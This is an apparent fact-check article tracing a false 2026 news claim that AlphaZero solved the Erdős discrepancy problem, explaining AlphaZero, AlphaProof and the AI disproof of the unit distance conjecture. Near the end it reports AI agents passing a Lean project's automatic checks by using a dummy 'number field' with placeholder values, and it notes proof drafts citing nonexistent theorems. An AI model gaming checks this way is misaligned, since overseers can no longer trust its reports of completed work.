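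There is also no sign that an AI system has settled an open variant. DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, on the solved case C = 2. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that a program's score was the number of terms it produced before a sum exceeded 2, plus a fraction reflecting how many progressions failed at the next term. Without human guidance, AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms before progress slowed, and its attempts remained far from the known maximum of 1,160.

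## 2017 to 2026: AlphaZero and DeepMind's mathematics

AlphaZero is older than AlphaEvolve and contains no language model. DeepMind built it to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works. The strongest chess programs of the time evaluated positions using criteria that human experts had refined over decades. AlphaZero instead starts with only the rules of the game and learns by playing against itself.

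### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f(s).

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v estimates the outcome of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), with a draw at 0. For chess the list has 4,672 entries, and AlphaZero sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero.

AlphaZero improves on these first guesses by searching ahead. It builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves, and during training it runs 800 simulations before each move. A simulation starts at the root and follows the branches until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the result enters the average for every move along the path. On the way down, each simulation picks the move a with the largest value of

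Q(a) + k × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the earlier simulations that chose a in this position, P(a) is the network's probability for a, and N(a) is the number of times simulations have chosen it. N is the total for all moves in the position, and k is a constant. The formula comes from AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind generalised into AlphaZero. Its first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and its second term favours moves with a high probability from the network but few simulations so far.

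Suppose a position has two moves, k = 1, and there have been 16 simulations. Fifteen took the first move, which has probability 0.8 and an average result of 0.1. One took the second, which has probability 0.2 and a result of 0.3. The formula gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.3 for the first move and 0.3 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.7 for the second, so the next simulation takes the second move.

After the last simulation, AlphaZero chooses a move based on how many times the simulations took each one from the root. In training it picks a move at random in proportion to these counts, and in matches it plays the move with the highest count.

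Traditional chess programs assume the best reply at every turn, so one badly misjudged position can distort the evaluation of a whole line of play. AlphaZero averages its network's evaluations of many positions, which lets some of the errors cancel. It also examines only about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program.

### How AlphaZero learns

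In training, AlphaZero plays both sides. When a game ends, the rules determine the result z. For every position in the game there is now a pair of guesses from the network, p and v, and something better to compare each of them with. The actual result z replaces the estimate v, and the proportions π in which the search chose the moves replace the probabilities p. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

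(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over all moves. The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second is smallest when p equals π, so it teaches the network to guess directly what the search took 800 simulations to find. The third discourages large parameters. A better network then makes the next searches better, which gives the network better targets to learn from.

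AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate the games and 64 more to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong. The method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the three games, and a network trained on chess cannot play Go.

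AlphaZero's method needs fixed rules that determine the position after any move, a finite list of moves, and a final score that a computer can calculate. Games also have to end, so Silver and colleagues stopped chess and shogi games that went on too long and counted them as draws.

### The discrepancy problem as a game

El Món says that the program predicted moves and discarded paths that led nowhere, which is a fair description of tree search. It does not give the rules of the game, but the natural choice is for the position to be the list of signs so far and for each move to add +1 or −1 to the end. The game would end when the sum along some homogeneous arithmetic progression exceeds C in absolute value, and the score would be the number of terms reached before that.

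This game meets all of AlphaZero's requirements. The rules are easy to program, because writing the nth term changes only the sums along steps that divide n. At the twelfth term, for example, the computer checks steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The program would play alone for a high score.

A trained network would have to recognise which legal signs lose, much as it recognises a lost position in chess. When C = 1, for example, both signs are legal at the third move after the opening + −, but +1 loses because it leaves no legal sign for the fourth. Moves 5, 7 and 9 also each have one safe sign and one that makes the next move impossible. A player who chooses randomly among the legal moves therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching 11 terms, the maximum.

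For C = 2, a bad sign can take much longer to cause a problem. For example, the 500th term counts towards the sum along step 250, which does not change again until the 750th term. With two possible moves at each turn, there are 510 ways to continue a sequence by one to eight signs, so 800 simulations spread evenly would reach only eight or nine signs ahead. Beyond that, the search would have to rely on the network's evaluations. Reaching a length close to the maximum would be an achievement, as AlphaEvolve reached only 200 when working without human guidance.

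But for C = 2, even perfect play could not get past 1,160 terms, because the 2014 SAT proof ruled out length 1,161. AlphaZero could at best equal a result that an ordinary SAT solver had already found. For C = 3, it might beat the record of 130,000 terms, but it could not play forever, since Tao's theorem implies that every C has a maximum length.

Such a game also could not have settled the problem before Tao did. Every run yields only a finite sequence, which can neither prove nor refute a statement about all infinite sequences. Even if AlphaZero repeatedly failed to get past some length, that would not settle the problem for even one value of C, because its search examines only a sample of the possible continuations, whereas the SAT proof covered them all.

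### When the finite object is the answer

Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice president of science, told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that the company has worked on mathematical problems with AI since 2018. DeepMind's best-known use of AlphaZero's method in mathematics was on whether a certain kind of finite object exists, a question that a search can settle.

That system, AlphaTensor, looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual method uses eight multiplications of numbers to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven, and applying it twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaTensor played a game that starts with a tensor, a three-dimensional table that encodes the calculation. Each move subtracts a simple tensor that corresponds to one multiplication, and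 the aim is to reach zero in as few moves as possible. For 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, AlphaTensor found a method that uses 47 multiplications.

A finished game of this kind produces a short recipe that anyone can check by expanding the algebra. The recipe is a complete answer for infinitely many matrices, or for all matrices of that size in arithmetic modulo 2. A finite list of signs does not give a complete answer about the infinite sequences that begin with it.

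In 2023 DeepMind researchers applied AlphaZero to a different open conjecture of Erdős, in *Finding Increasingly Large Extremal Graphs with AlphaZero and Tabu Search* (Mehrabian, Anand and colleagues). The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points, called nodes, with some pairs joined by edges. Erdős conjectured in 1975 that f(n), the largest number of edges a graph with n nodes can have without containing a triangle or a cycle of four edges, is close to n√n/(2√2) for large n. Mathematicians have proved that, as n grows, f(n)/(n√n) cannot end up below 1/(2√2), about 0.35, or above 1/2. They know f(n) exactly only up to n = 53.

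In DeepMind's game, a position is any graph with n nodes, and a move adds or removes one edge. The score is

number of edges − number of triangles − number of 4-cycles.

A pentagon, for instance, has five edges and a score of 5. A diagonal adds a sixth edge but also creates a triangle and a 4-cycle, so the score falls to 4. Every score is a proven lower bound for f(n), even if the graph contains triangles or 4-cycles, because deleting one edge from each of them leaves a permitted graph with at least as many edges as the score.

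Mehrabian and colleagues compared AlphaZero with tabu search, a standard method that repeatedly makes the best available change but cannot reverse its most recent ones. Starting from a graph without edges, AlphaZero did well only up to about 30 nodes. The researchers attribute this to the long games, which make it hard to tell how much each move contributed to the final score. The longest game had 434 moves, while a perfect discrepancy game for C = 2 would take 1,160.

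Both methods improved greatly when they started from good graphs that were one to four nodes smaller. Tabu search then beat the best known lower bounds for every size from 64 to 134, and for many larger sizes up to 190. AlphaZero also beat the earlier bounds for many sizes when it started from graphs that tabu search had found. But it only matched tabu search on 41 of the 47 sizes from 54 to 100, and fell one edge short on the other six.

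Mehrabian and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from starting with smaller graphs and that learning had added nothing. They suggest that learning didn't help because fast search methods already existed for this problem and the best graphs can be extremely rare. At 96 nodes, only one run found a graph with a score of 411. Another possible reason is that AlphaZero trains for good results on average, whereas a mathematician needs to find a record graph only once.

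The new graphs did not settle Erdős's conjecture, because each graph gives a bound for a single n and the conjecture is about the limit as n grows. Of the DeepMind studies discussed here, this one comes closest to what El Món describes, but it does not involve sign sequences. A news search for AlphaZero together with the discrepancy problem found only El Món's two articles.

### Proof as a game

However, a proof is also finite, even if its theorem covers infinitely many cases, so a program could play a game whose moves are steps of a proof instead of terms of a sequence.

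Lean makes this possible by keeping a list of goals, the statements that remain to be proved. A command called a tactic either proves a goal or replaces it with simpler ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

One example is the claim that the first n terms of the alternating sequence + − + − ... add up to 0 if n is even and 1 if n is odd. The induction tactic replaces this claim with two goals. The first is to prove the case n = 0, where the sum is 0. The second is to prove that if the claim holds for n, it also holds for n + 1, which follows because the next term is +1 after an even number of terms and −1 after an odd number. A few moves therefore prove the claim for every n, while adding up terms could check only finitely many cases.

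| | Chess | Discrepancy game | Proof in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The pieces on the board | The signs so far | The goals that remain |
| Move | A legal chess move | +1 or −1 | A tactic |
| Aim | Checkmate | As many terms as possible | No goals left |
| What success establishes | A win against one opponent | A sequence of that length exists | The theorem is true |

DeepMind built AlphaProof to play this game. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the system as inspired by AlphaZero. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), its search tree has proof states as positions and tactics as moves. When the search reaches a new state, the network generates several tactics and Lean tries them. As in AlphaZero, the network also estimates how promising a state is. *Automating Formal Verification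 with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) identifies this estimate as what AlphaProof added to Hypertree Proof Search, an earlier tree-search prover.

Proofs required some changes to the search. A chess player needs only one good move, but a tactic such as induction creates several goals and the prover has to prove all of them, so the tactic is worth no more than its hardest goal. AlphaProof's tree has "AND" nodes for this. A tactic is also text that can mention any formula or earlier theorem, so AlphaProof's network, unlike AlphaZero's, cannot assign a probability to every possible move. It proposes a few candidates instead.

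Their training differs even more. AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters, while AlphaProof's begins as a language model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens (fragments of words and symbols) of code and mathematics. AlphaProof has no opponent to supply new challenges, so it needs a large stock of problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that a version of its Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. According to Nature Asia (2025), this produced a training set of 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each one, and every proof that Lean accepts becomes training material. Even a badly translated problem can be useful, because AlphaProof can try to disprove it.

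AlphaProof can also keep learning while it works on a problem. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof then generated variations of the problems and trained on those until it found full solutions. It solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, and another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The combined score was 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. However, some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Timothy Gowers, who had started Polymath5, was one of the two graders and was very impressed by one of the constructions.

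In principle, AlphaProof could try to prove the discrepancy theorem. Its starting position would be the Lean statement of Problem 67, and a completed game would be a valid proof for every sign sequence and every C. The game El Món describes is different because it is a search through signs, not proofs.

### AlphaProof Nexus and the Erdős problems

DeepMind used AlphaProof on open Erdős problems. In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues presented a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. *Science* published the paper in October, as SMC España reported in *Diseñan AlphaProof Nexus, una nueva herramienta de IA para abordar demostraciones matemáticas* (2026).

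In AlphaProof Nexus, a language model writes a proof in Lean and may leave gaps marked `sorry`. Lean reports errors, the model revises its draft, and it can call AlphaProof to fill individual gaps. The full version runs several such provers at once and stores their drafts in a shared collection. Other language models compare the drafts, and the results give each draft an Elo rating, as used in chess. The system uses a relative of AlphaZero's selection formula to choose which drafts to develop further, so that it favors promising drafts but still tries others.

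DeepMind ran the full version on the 353 Erdős problems that had formal statements in its Formal Conjectures collection. It solved nine, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. Two of them had been open for 56 years. The count includes variants and separate parts of the same problem. Problem 67 was not among the nine, and the collection had already marked it as solved.

One of the nine concerns van der Waerden numbers. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that, however the whole numbers from 1 to N are split into two classes, at least one class contains an arithmetic progression of length k. Van der Waerden's theorem, which had inspired Erdős to ask about discrepancy, guarantees that these numbers exist. AlphaProof Nexus proved that the difference between W(k + 1) and W(k) goes to infinity as k grows, which is a variant of Problem 138.

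Problem 125 shows how the parts of the system work together. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B make up at least some fixed positive fraction of the numbers up to N for all large N, and the answer is no.

The proof uses a power of 3 and a power of 4 that are both close to some number X. The members of A below X are then at most about X/2, and those of B at most about X/3, so their sums reach at most about 5X/6. Any sum with a larger member is at least about X, which leaves a gap between about 5X/6 and X. The proof combines such gaps at many scales to push the fraction below any fixed level. In one attempt, AlphaProof proved every missing step in the draft except the central one. The language model split that step into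 simpler statements, and after some more revisions AlphaProof proved them all.

A later comparison showed that the nine solutions depended little on AlphaZero's kind of search. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave the same problems to a basic system that had only the language model and Lean's error messages, and it solved all nine. AlphaProof's tree search on its own solved none. The basic system cost two to five times as much as the full system on Problems 125 and 138, but only about half as much on the others. The researchers credit its success to better language models and Lean's feedback.

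Checking the proofs in Lean was essential because many failed drafts looked better than they were. Some relied on a single unproved statement that only reworded the problem, and others cited theorems that do not exist. But Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For Problem 125, the system first proved a version that used a different notion of density, and had to solve the problem again after the researchers corrected the statement.

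In another test, AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. General language models soon did better. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that in August, at a similar cost, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of the same conjectures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%.

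## November 2026: checking the reports claim by claim

DeepMind has worked on many of Erdős's problems, but none of its known studies matches the story in El Món. The two articles have no byline or correction. They appeared in November 2026, but their text doesn't give the day. They name no paper, journal or researcher, and credit the work only to the DeepMind team. Erdős is the only mathematician they describe. No other outlet seems to have carried the story.

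The Spanish and Catalan versions match sentence by sentence, so one is almost certainly a translation of the other. The Catalan is probably the translation, because it contains two mistakes that a person writing in Catalan would be unlikely to make. One subheading has "de lls matemàtics" for "of the mathematicians", but Catalan combines "of the" into one word, *dels*, while Spanish uses two, *de los*. Near the end, the Catalan text has the English word "Handbook" where the Spanish has *resuelta*, "solved". These mistakes suggest that software translated the Spanish text and that nobody read the result closely, but they don't show who or what wrote the original story.

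### The claims and the record

| El Món's claim | The record |
|---|---|
| The problem had been open since 1932. | Erdős posed it around 1932, and Tao proved the conjecture in 2015. |
| Erdős posed it 80 years ago. | By 2026 the problem was about 94 years old. |
| AlphaZero solved it. | No known paper or DeepMind announcement reports this, and DeepMind's own page on the problem credits Tao. |
| Experts are in shock. | The articles name no expert. |
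| The result matters for satellite communications and the security of bank data. | The articles give no source and no explanation. |
| Laboratories are now aiming at the Riemann hypothesis. | A proof found with AI appeared on 20 November 2026. |

The articles, including El Món's, also don't say whether the answer to Erdős's question is yes or no. He asked whether every infinite sign sequence has infinite discrepancy. The articles call the solution counterintuitive and technically elegant but don't describe it.

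The reports describe the task as finding a sequence whose sums never get too large, but they omit the condition that this must also hold for sums of every second term, every third term, and so on. The task AlphaZero supposedly completed is trivial as described, because the alternating sequence satisfies it. If the missing condition is included, the task is impossible, because Tao's theorem rules out any such sequence.

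The claim about satellites and banks is hard to connect to the mathematics. Satellite navigation uses finite, repeating codes made of +1s and −1s. Engineers choose them so that a receiver can tell each code apart from shifted copies of itself and from other satellites' codes. Tao proved that certain infinite sequences don't exist, so his theorem doesn't provide codes for satellites to transmit. El Món writes that resolving "numerical discrepancies" is fundamental to these technologies, so the writer may have taken "discrepancy" in its everyday sense of a mismatch between figures.

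The remark about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, may have been reasonable when El Món published it. Internazionale's *L’ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published the proof he had found with one of its Claude models. El Món's articles soon went out of date if they were published before 20 November, but if they came out later, the writer had missed some of the biggest mathematical news of the year.

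### The Erdős problem that AI solved in May

An AI system did solve a different famous Erdős problem six months earlier. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. This unit distance problem is number 90 in the database that lists the discrepancy problem as number 67. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved his conjecture about the answer.

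Nine points spaced 1 apart in a line give eight pairs at distance 1, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. A large square grid of n points gives about 2n, because nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

A finer grid does better. If the spacing is 1/5, a move of five places along a row has length 1, and so does a move of three places one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting all directions, there are 12 such moves, so a large grid has about 6n pairs. A spacing of 1/65 allows 36 moves and gives about 18n pairs. But a finer grid also needs more points before most of them are far enough from the edge to have all their partners. By balancing these effects, Erdős reached

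n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs for some constant c > 0. Since log log n goes to infinity, the exponent sinks towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could prevent this. OpenAI's model proved that there are a fixed number δ > 0 and arrangements of n points, for infinitely many n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof. The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole numbers. The proof replaces these with more complicated number systems, which form grids in f complex dimensions, where f can be as large as one likes. Certain moves in such a grid change every coordinate by a complex number of absolute value 1. Keeping only one coordinate of each point maps the grid into the plane, where two points that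 differ by one of these moves are one unit apart.

The flattened set has at most K^f points, and on average each has at least L^f partners at distance 1, where K and L are constants greater than 1. Since

L^f = (K^f)^δ with δ = log L / log K,

the average number of partners is at least the number of points to the power δ. The difficulty is to find number systems for which K and L stay the same as f grows. Number theorists already had the tools for this, in work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich on infinite towers of number systems. But according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), nobody had successfully applied ideas from that branch of mathematics to this problem.

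Alon and colleagues work out an example with a δ of about 6.24 × 10^−38. Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, raised δ to 0.014. The true maximum is still unknown, since the best upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to verify the proof before announcing it, and Alon and colleagues describe their simplified version as human-verified. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, also reported that the result is correct, but raised questions about credit and openness. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, another of the nine, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model had not credited very similar ideas in the literature. She said this would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew of those ideas.

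Computer checks followed within weeks. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean proof of 14,831 lines. A separate proof, by a system called Aleph Prover, has about 33,000 lines. Both assume two earlier theorems about the towers of number systems, so neither derives the whole result from the axioms. The researchers behind the shorter proof checked its two assumptions by hand against the original sources.

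AlphaZero was not involved. OpenAI says its model is a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem in particular. OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one.

### Two earlier false claims

In October 2025, seven months before the unit distance result, OpenAI drew criticism for a claim about problems in the same database. The mathematician Mark Sellke had posted that the company's language model GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all open for decades. As The Decoder pointed out, this made it sound as if the model had produced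 the proofs itself.

GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, replied "This is embarrassing", that the post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised. Bloom still thought the model's ability to search the literature was useful and impressive.

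The false claim about GPT-5 came from treating "listed as open" as if it meant "unsolved". El Món did not have that excuse, because the database lists the discrepancy problem as solved. Both claims credited a machine with mathematics that people had already published. GPT-5 had at least found the papers, but nothing indicates that AlphaZero did anything with the discrepancy problem. The GPT-5 claim also came from a company executive who named the model, so people who knew better could respond directly. OpenAI had become more careful by the time of the unit distance proof. Sellke and one other person there asked Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, to check the proof.

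The other precedent is closer to El Món's story and much more obscure. *AI Solves the Erdős Discrepancy Problem*, an unsigned blog post of 2 December 2025, makes the same false claim. It credits unnamed researchers who used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that AlphaZero uses, but it names no program.

The post misstates the problem in two ways. It says Erdős conjectured that the sums have a limit, when he conjectured that they have none. It also describes the problem as being about the sums of any "subsequence", without mentioning homogeneous arithmetic progressions. That version is easy, because every infinite sign sequence contains infinitely many +1s or infinitely many −1s, and picking out only those terms makes the sum as large as one likes in absolute value.

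Much of the rest is general advice on using AI, with links to recommended AI tools, including a fact-checker. The site may earn a commission on some of them, according to a notice at the end.

### Where El Món's story may have come from

El Món cites no sources, so any account of how the error arose is inference. Confusion with the unit distance result would explain much of it. Erdős posed that problem in 1946, 80 years before 2026, and the figure was common in the coverage. In *¿Cómo ha resuelto una IA un problema matemático?*, published in July on the Spanish news site elDiario.es, Farrés (2026) wrote that the problem had gone unsolved for 80 years. He added that Erdős's prize had gone unclaimed for eight decades, the period El Món also gives, although Bloom dates the first prize offer to 1982.

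Headlines also tended not to name the problem. *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem* (Devlin) and *An AI solution to an 80‑year‑old problem has shocked mathematicians* (Lee, 2026) name it only in the text. The web address of Scientific American's article also refers to an 80-year-old Erdős problem, probably from an earlier headline. Someone who read only the headlines and then looked up a famous Erdős problem could easily have picked the wrong one.

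The tone also matches. Experts called the method for unit distances "elegant", and Lee's headline describes mathematicians as being in shock. El Món says that the solution would never occur to a human because it "doesn't seem logical". Gowers, another of the nine who wrote the companion paper, admits there that he had never thought of trying to disprove the unit distance conjecture. But much of this language is common in reporting on AI, and no single phrase is strong evidence.

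The unit distance result also doesn't explain the mention of AlphaZero, since the model behind that result belonged to a different company and was a different kind of program. DeepMind's place in the story may come from AlphaProof Nexus, which SMC España described in Spanish on 8 October, only weeks before El Món's articles. A reader could have remembered DeepMind, Erdős and a name beginning with "Alpha".

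The problem's name, the +1s and −1s and the year 1932 must have come from somewhere else, probably older coverage of the discrepancy problem. Science News' *83-year-old math problem solved*, which reported Tao's proof, gives the year as 1932 and the time taken to solve the problem as more than 80 years. Scientific American also gave more than 80 years in 2015 and mentioned computerised attempts. Both were right at the time. El Món's "1932" and "80 years ago" would be consistent in a text from about 2012 to 2015, but not if somebody reused it in 2026 without updating the number of years.

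Older coverage could even have suggested that a computer solved the problem, if someone read only part of it. Physics Today's *UC professor publishes proof of elusive math problem* (2015) dates the question to around 1932, then describes Konev and Lisitsa's computer proof, and mentions Tao only at the end of the paragraph. But AlphaZero dates from 2017, so no text from 2015 can have credited it.

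A mixture therefore seems more likely than either origin alone, with the problem and its date coming from older coverage and the news of an AI success from 2026. However, the blog post of December 2025 made this mistake more than five months before the unit distance result, so the mistake can arise without that result. El Món may have drawn on a similar text and replaced "reinforcement learning" with AlphaZero, the best-known program that uses it, though its report shares no distinctive wording with the blog post.

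It is also unclear whether a person or a language model put the pieces together. Language models can fluently blend unrelated facts, which would explain why the articles sound so confident and contain so few names, but a hurried writer can do the same. The errors in the Catalan version concern only the translation.

### Checks that would have caught the error

The quickest check is to look up the problem. The entry for Problem 67, as primereboot copied it in January 2026, ten months before El Món's articles, reads "This is true, and was proved by Tao". A "proved" entry with a reference is more reliable than an "open" one, as the GPT-5 episode showed, because readers can look up the reference. "Open" means only that Bloom knows of no solution, and one may still exist.

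A reference matters because unsupported claims on the internet that a problem is solved, or unsolved, are weak evidence. An anonymous commenter wrote in May 2024, below Kalai's 2015 post announcing Tao's solution, that the problem was "now unsolved". The commenter gave no reason, and Tao's paper is still in *Discrete Analysis*.

The next step is to look for a named paper about the new result. DeepMind published one for AlphaProof Nexus, and Mehrabian and colleagues published one when they did apply AlphaZero to a conjecture of Erdős. Even readers who can't follow the proof can learn from such a paper's opening lines which problem it addresses and what the answer is. Experts need this information too. Gowers first heard of the unit distance result in a video call, misunderstood, and spent an evening adjusting his worldview to the idea that AI had proved the conjecture. He learned of his mistake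 the next morning from an email about the result. El Món's readers had no comparable source.

A formal proof is the strongest check, but only if it proves the right statement. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes how its AI agents tried to write the unit distance proof in Lean, whose library lacked nearly all of the number theory they needed. The project's rules forbade them to assume the missing results as axioms. The agents instead defined a "number field" as a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Lean accepted the code, and it passed the project's automatic checks, but it proved nothing about actual number fields. The attempt later stalled because the geometric steps needed the actual objects.

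The same thing could happen with sign sequences. A Lean proof that some infinite sign sequence keeps its ordinary sums between −1 and 1 would be easy to write, since the alternating sequence does so. That statement fits El Món's description of the challenge fairly well, but proving it would not prove Erdős's conjecture. Somebody has to read the formal statement and confirm that it covers every sequence, every bound and sums at every step size, and that it uses the usual definitions.

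Alpöge published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long, on 20 November. According to Internazionale, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its mathematical library, confirmed on 21 November that both the statement and the proof were correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT repeated the checks independently, and one of them ran for more than 72 hours.

DeepMind's own collection has included a formal statement of the discrepancy problem all along. If DeepMind had announced a Lean proof of it in November 2026, that would have been real news, but as a computer check of a theorem Tao had proved eleven years earlier.
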